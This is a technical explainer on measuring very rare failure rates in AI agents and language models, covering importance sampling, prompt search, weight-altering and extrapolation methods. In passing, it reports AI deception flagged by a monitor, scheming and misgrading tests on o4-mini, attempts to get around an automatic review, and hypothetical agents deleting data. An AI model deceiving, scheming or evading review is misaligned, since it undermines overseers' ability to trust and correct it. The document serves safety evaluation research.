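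Other weaknesses are specific to one agent. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained against an early KataGo checkpoint worked poorly against later ones. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) reports different weaknesses for two agents that look for a target in a house. Uni-NaVid's success rate was 37.3 percentage points lower when it had to cover more of the route before the target came into view. For DD-PPO, the most important factor was how much of the target's room had a view of the target, with a difference of 28.5 points.

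The study defines each weakness as a quantity that a computer can calculate from the layout. This is much more useful than a list of failed episodes, because a tester can generate as many examples as needed. But differences of 20 to 40 points in the success rate involve common failures, which provide plenty of examples to learn such a description from, while an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes provides very few.

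A good description of a known weakness can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to measure it. Suppose one starting situation in 1,000 belongs to a known weak region and the agent fails in 1% of those, which adds 1 in 100,000 to p. If the tester can generate situations from that region in their normal proportions, about 470 episodes are enough to estimate its contribution to within a factor of three, compared with 470,000 random episodes. But the tester would still need about 300,000 random episodes without a failure outside the region to show with 95% confidence that all such failures together add less than another 1 in 100,000.

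## Does the same problem arise for language-model agents?

A tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p per episode, whether the agent is a language model or a simulated humanoid. The two differ in where the risk comes from and how much of it the tester can control.

### Randomness in the prompt and in the output

For a language model, the prompt and the task take the place of the initial condition x. The hidden randomness Z now includes the random draw of each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce 99,999 harmless answers and then a harmful one. If the developer sets the model to always pick the most likely token, this randomness disappears and the risk depends only on the prompts.

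In the 2018 experiments, the tester could choose x but not control Z. A tester with access to a language model's token probabilities can also change the output distribution, then correct for the change with importance weights. Suppose an agent deletes a database only if it makes two unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it fails once in a million episodes. If the tester raises each probability to one half, a quarter of the episodes end in failure. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the weighted failure rate is still one in a million.

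This can help even when an agent is equally likely to fail from every starting situation, so that choosing x doesn't help. Replies from websites, tools and users are still random, but they don't affect the weight as long as they depend on the agent's actions in the same way as in normal use.

The main difficulty is output length. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that GPT-2 Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. An output's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small mismatches accumulate. For example, if the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight of a 50-token output typically varies by a factor of 2, and that of a 10,000-token output by a factor of 22,000. A longer prompt adds no factors, because the tester doesn't change the prompt's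 probability.

### What a reported zero means

Developers mostly measure failure rates by counting. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives several examples. In one, OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged about 170 responses (0.17%), enough to measure the flagged share to within about 15%.

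In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o4-mini model against scheming. In one of their tests, the unwanted behaviour was misgrading, and they found no cases in 2,800 rollouts after the training. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate in that test was below about 1 in 930. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the test would still have a 76% chance of finding no misgrading.

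The September 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a share of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. We can interpret this figure only if we know the number of samples. Zero failures in 100 samples is compatible with a failure rate of 3%, while zero failures in 100,000 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000.

### Searching for prompts that cause failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) choose the prompts and let the outputs vary at random, much as Uesato and colleagues chose starting poses. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The prompts come from nine school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each problem.

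The failures were heavily concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when a sugar-to-water ratio included exactly one cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find such values:

1. Give every possible value of each blank the same probability, and test a batch of prompts.
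2. Calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, using importance weights to correct for the way the prompts were chosen.
3. Move each blank's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the new probabilities, for ten rounds in total.
5. Mix the final distribution with the original one to limit the weights, and use it to estimate the failure rate.

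A test counts as a failure if the majority vote of several answers is wrong. The table shows the number of prompts random testing needed divided by the number the guided test needed for a confidence interval of the same width, when a tenth of the final distribution came from the original one.

| Model and problem | Vote of 4 answers | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
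| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Voting helps because it makes the outcome depend more on the prompt and less on chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a prompt 70% of the time, a vote among 16 answers fails about 97% of the time, counting ties as failures. If it gives that wrong answer 10% of the time, the vote fails about once in 16,000 times. Voting therefore moves each prompt's chance of failure, f(x), towards 0 or 1, where choosing x saves the most. But voting changes the system under test. A company that shows its users a single answer needs the failure rate of single answers, and Kim and colleagues say their method may work less well for those.

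The savings also depend on using the best batch size for each case, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. Kim and colleagues could compare batch sizes without rerunning the model because they drew from saved answers, with at least 16 for every version of each problem, or about 1.6 million per problem.

Despite the paper's title, most of the failure rates it reports are well above 1 in 100,000. On problem 0, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed about once in 3,900 tests and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about once in 1,600. Where a model never failed in a million tests, the paper gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 190,000 at 99% confidence. That bound meets the five-nines standard, but it comes from ordinary counting.

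At a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the search might never start, because the probabilities do not change if no prompt in a batch causes a failure. With 10,000 prompts per batch, ten rounds have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

### Changing the model's weights

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* keeps the prompt fixed, changes the model, and uses the altered model as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. The tester first defines the failure as a yes-or-no property of the output. Since failures are too rare to learn from at the start, the tester also chooses a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely and that gradient-based training can increase. If the failure is an output containing a particular token, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all steps.

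The method then works as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the altered model, which is initially identical to the original.
2. Adjust its weights to increase S − λR, where S is the surrogate, R measures how far the token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.
3. Raise λ if the importance weights are more unequal than a set target, and lower it if they are less so. Once at least a tenth of the outputs contain the event, use only the weights of those outputs.
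4. After 300 rounds, stop changing the model, draw new outputs and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The variance of the estimate shows why the penalty is necessary. If a share r of the altered model's outputs contain the event, the squared relative error with N outputs is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly the altered model has raised the probabilities of different failing outputs, and it is 0 if they have all risen by the same factor. The surrogate increases r, and the penalty is meant to keep D small.

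Most of the error must come from unequal weights, which D measures, rather than from r. In five examples with ten-token outputs, between 17% and 62% of the altered model's outputs contained the event. If r were 30% and the weights were equal (D = 0), an estimate from 128 outputs would have a standard error of only 14% of the true value. But for 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates from 128 outputs were, on average, within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

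The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. Most events were a single token appearing somewhere in the output. For 50-token GPT-2 outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten took about 1,100 outputs, compared with 92 million using random sampling. Including training, this took about 37 minutes of GPU time instead of 25 days, roughly a 950-fold reduction. For events in this range, computing time fell by an average of more than 800-fold at all three output lengths and every accuracy target shown.

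For ten-token outputs, training the altered model saves time only if the event's probability, p, is below about 1 in 15,000. Training takes 213 seconds, long enough to draw about 46,000 random outputs, and random testing needs about 3/p outputs to estimate p within a factor of ten.

The savings were smaller for events that required three words. The table shows some results for ten-token outputs. In the last column, a value below 1 means the method used more computation than random testing.

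| Words the output must contain | Probability | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in this order | 1 in 9,700 | 113-fold | 0.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090-fold | 35 |
| "the", "was", "village", in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 58-fold | 0.6 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196-fold | 11 |

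Three words can appear in six orders, and the altered model has to produce each order often enough. A real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, could happen in far more than six ways.

The researchers also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly cuts an output at a random point, rewrites the rest and favours higher-scoring versions. With about 1.4 times the computing budget and the same surrogate, it gave fairly good probability estimates for two events more likely than 1 in 100,000, but found no examples of three rarer ones. Its sampling runs can pass a standard convergence check even when they never find the event.

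Single tokens are unusually convenient test events because their log-probability is an obvious surrogate. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, one suggested surrogate rewards delete commands, since the failure can't happen without one. The altered model would also issue many delete commands that fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A surrogate that leaves out one way of deleting data would be worse, because the estimate could miss those failures. In a preliminary test with one altered model, errors grew both when the event required words that were not in the surrogate and when other words could also count as the event.

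### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a certain failure rarer, so they have versions from before and after the fine-tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), uses the difference between the two. It needs the token probabilities of both versions, which a developer has and which anyone can calculate for a model with public weights.

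The main example is Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the time this test takes can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand outputs from each version of the model typically contain no failures, so they can't show whether fine-tuning reduced the failure rate. Random testing needed roughly 360,000 outputs in total to show that it had.

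**Amplify.** For each token, ALE takes the log-probability before fine-tuning and subtracts the log-probability afterwards. It adds α times this difference to the earlier model's log-probability, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go further in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. Suppose the model has only two choices, and fine-tuning lowered the probability of the unsafe one from 1% to 0.1%. At α = 1 that probability is about 9%, and at α = 2 about 51%.

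The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α until failures become so common that the curve flattens. In its locate step, ALE looks for a point near the upper end of the linear part by measuring how far the outputs at each α have moved from the earlier model's distribution. This requires generating outputs but not judging them.

**Estimate.** The tester then judges 1,024 new outputs at the chosen point α*. In the password example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the outputs failed. The extrapolation to any other point β is

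log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*) · s

where P is the failure rate and s is the slope of its logarithm. We can calculate s from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities p_α(y) of all failing outputs y, so

s = Σ [p_α(y) / P(α)] · (d/dα) log p_α(y)

The bracketed term is the fraction of failures in which the output is y. The slope is therefore the average, over failures, of the rate at which each output's log-probability changes with α, which we can compute directly from the token probabilities.

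Extrapolating from 4.5 to −1 covers 5.5 steps, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three. The line must also stay straight over the whole distance, and measurements at α* alone can't confirm that.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 cases with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. Each case is the failure rate of one model version on one coding task. Short expressions account for 29 cases, and the other 12 involve five complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark for secure code. For the functions, ALE required generating about 2,700 outputs per pair of model versions and judging 1,024 of them. Estimating a failure rate of 9 in 100,000 to within a factor of three by random testing would require generating and judging about 52,000 outputs. ALE therefore saves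 the most when judging is expensive.

The count of 37 out of 41 leaves out one pair of versions for which ALE gave no estimate, because more than half of the outputs at the chosen point failed. Its two estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, and including them would make the result 37 out of 43. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule excluding such cases after they had seen this pair's true rates. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of α*. In a separate test, moving it one step higher left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three.

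### Do rare failures resemble common ones?

ALE's amplified models resemble the weaker agents in Uesato and colleagues' 2018 work, since both fail often enough to help researchers learn about a system that rarely fails. But Uesato and colleagues used the weaker agents only to choose which situations to test, and then ran the finished agent. Their method still works if the predictor is wrong about the agent's general tendency to fail. ALE extrapolates to estimate that tendency, without requiring any outputs from the fine-tuned model. If the trend changes over the extrapolated range, nothing in the method corrects the estimate.

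ALE also uses the same failures to calculate an importance-sampling estimate, which is closer to the 2018 approach. This estimate doesn't need a straight line, but the amplified model must produce the failures that matter for the fine-tuned one. Reichherzer and colleagues checked this by calculating coverage, the share of the target model's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows the ratio of each estimate to the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect match.

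| Task | Counted failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| Reading a YAML file, training step 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Reading a YAML file, training step 9 | 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Checking a search pattern | 1 in 5,300 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Choosing a key size | 1 in 11,000 | 94% | 1.9 | 0.80 |

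At similar failure rates, the rare failures resembled the common ones in two of these four tasks but not in the other two. A tester can't calculate coverage in advance, because doing so requires a sample of the rare failures. Coverage is also a strict measure. Two programs that make the same mistake in different words count as different, so zero coverage alone doesn't prove that the failures were of a new kind.

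YAML is a text format for data, and some functions for reading it can run code hidden in the file. In the YAML task, fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function. In all 13 failures that Reichherzer and colleagues counted at steps 8 and 9, the program used the safe function but didn't handle the error that a malicious file causes. Reversing the fine-tuning makes the unsafe function common, but there is no reason it should do the same for missing error handling.

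The accurate extrapolation at step 8 looks like a coincidence. If the model had used the unsafe function as often as the extrapolation implies, about four of the 50,000 outputs would have failed that way, but none did. The extrapolation also implies that one more training step cut the failure rate by a factor of nine, but the counted rate barely changed.

Making failures more common can even cause a sample to miss the ones that contribute most to the estimate. In one experiment on the short expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues drew samples at higher values of α and reweighted them. Two steps above α*, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three. At three steps, the typical error was still small, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The new sample lacked a single output that had supplied 99% of that estimate at two steps.

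### Forecasting and steering

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as a model receives more queries. They measure how likely individual queries are to trigger the behaviour, then extrapolate to the much larger number of queries after release. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of triggering it, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance rises tenfold each time the number of queries does, so the trend suggests a 1 in 100 chance for the most dangerous of a million. Like ALE, this method depends on the trend continuing, and the forecast could be wrong if the smaller sample is missing a kind of query that appears after release.

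Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. They use examples of the harmful behaviour to find a direction in which to shift these numbers, use a small judged sample to choose the size of the shift, and reweight the outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method needs examples of the failure first, and for much rarer failures, finding them may be as hard as the original problem.

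Reichherzer and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' rule for choosing where to sample, using ALE's amplified models instead of shifted activations. On the short expressions, the rule's typical error was 19%, compared with 36% for ALE's extrapolation, but it required about four times as many judged outputs.

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read the answers can't reweight outputs. The tester can still use the search by Kim and colleagues, which needs only the answers and a way to check them.

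### Longer episodes, larger models and unexpected failures

These methods have so far worked on short outputs. Iterative Unalignment's tests used outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, and the YAML functions were 46 to 134 tokens long. An agent that repairs software may write thousands of tokens while responding to results from many other programs. The error didn't grow steadily with length between 10 and 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but the weights of much longer outputs could still become too unequal to use.

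The models were also small. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 Small to reach the same accuracy on comparable ten-token events, possibly because its vocabulary is five times as large. Checking the estimates takes a large part of the computation. For the single-token events alone, the researchers ran the models on about 25 million batches of 128 sequences.

Experiments on Iterative Unalignment and ALE have used one fixed prompt at a time. To estimate p for normal use, a tester would have to repeat the measurement for many prompts or find one altered model that works for all of them. Combining guided prompts with guided outputs might do this, but the experiments don't test that combination.

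For realistic failures, the judge can also limit the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes and an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000. A million random episodes would produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge flags an episode, correctly or not.

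All of these methods also require someone to define the failure in advance. A tester who measures how often an agent deletes data learns nothing about how often it leaks a password. The YAML experiment revealed an unexpected failure because its test ran each program on a malicious file instead of only checking for the unsafe function. Even so, testing 150,000 random outputs from the fine-tuned models turned up 13 examples of this failure.
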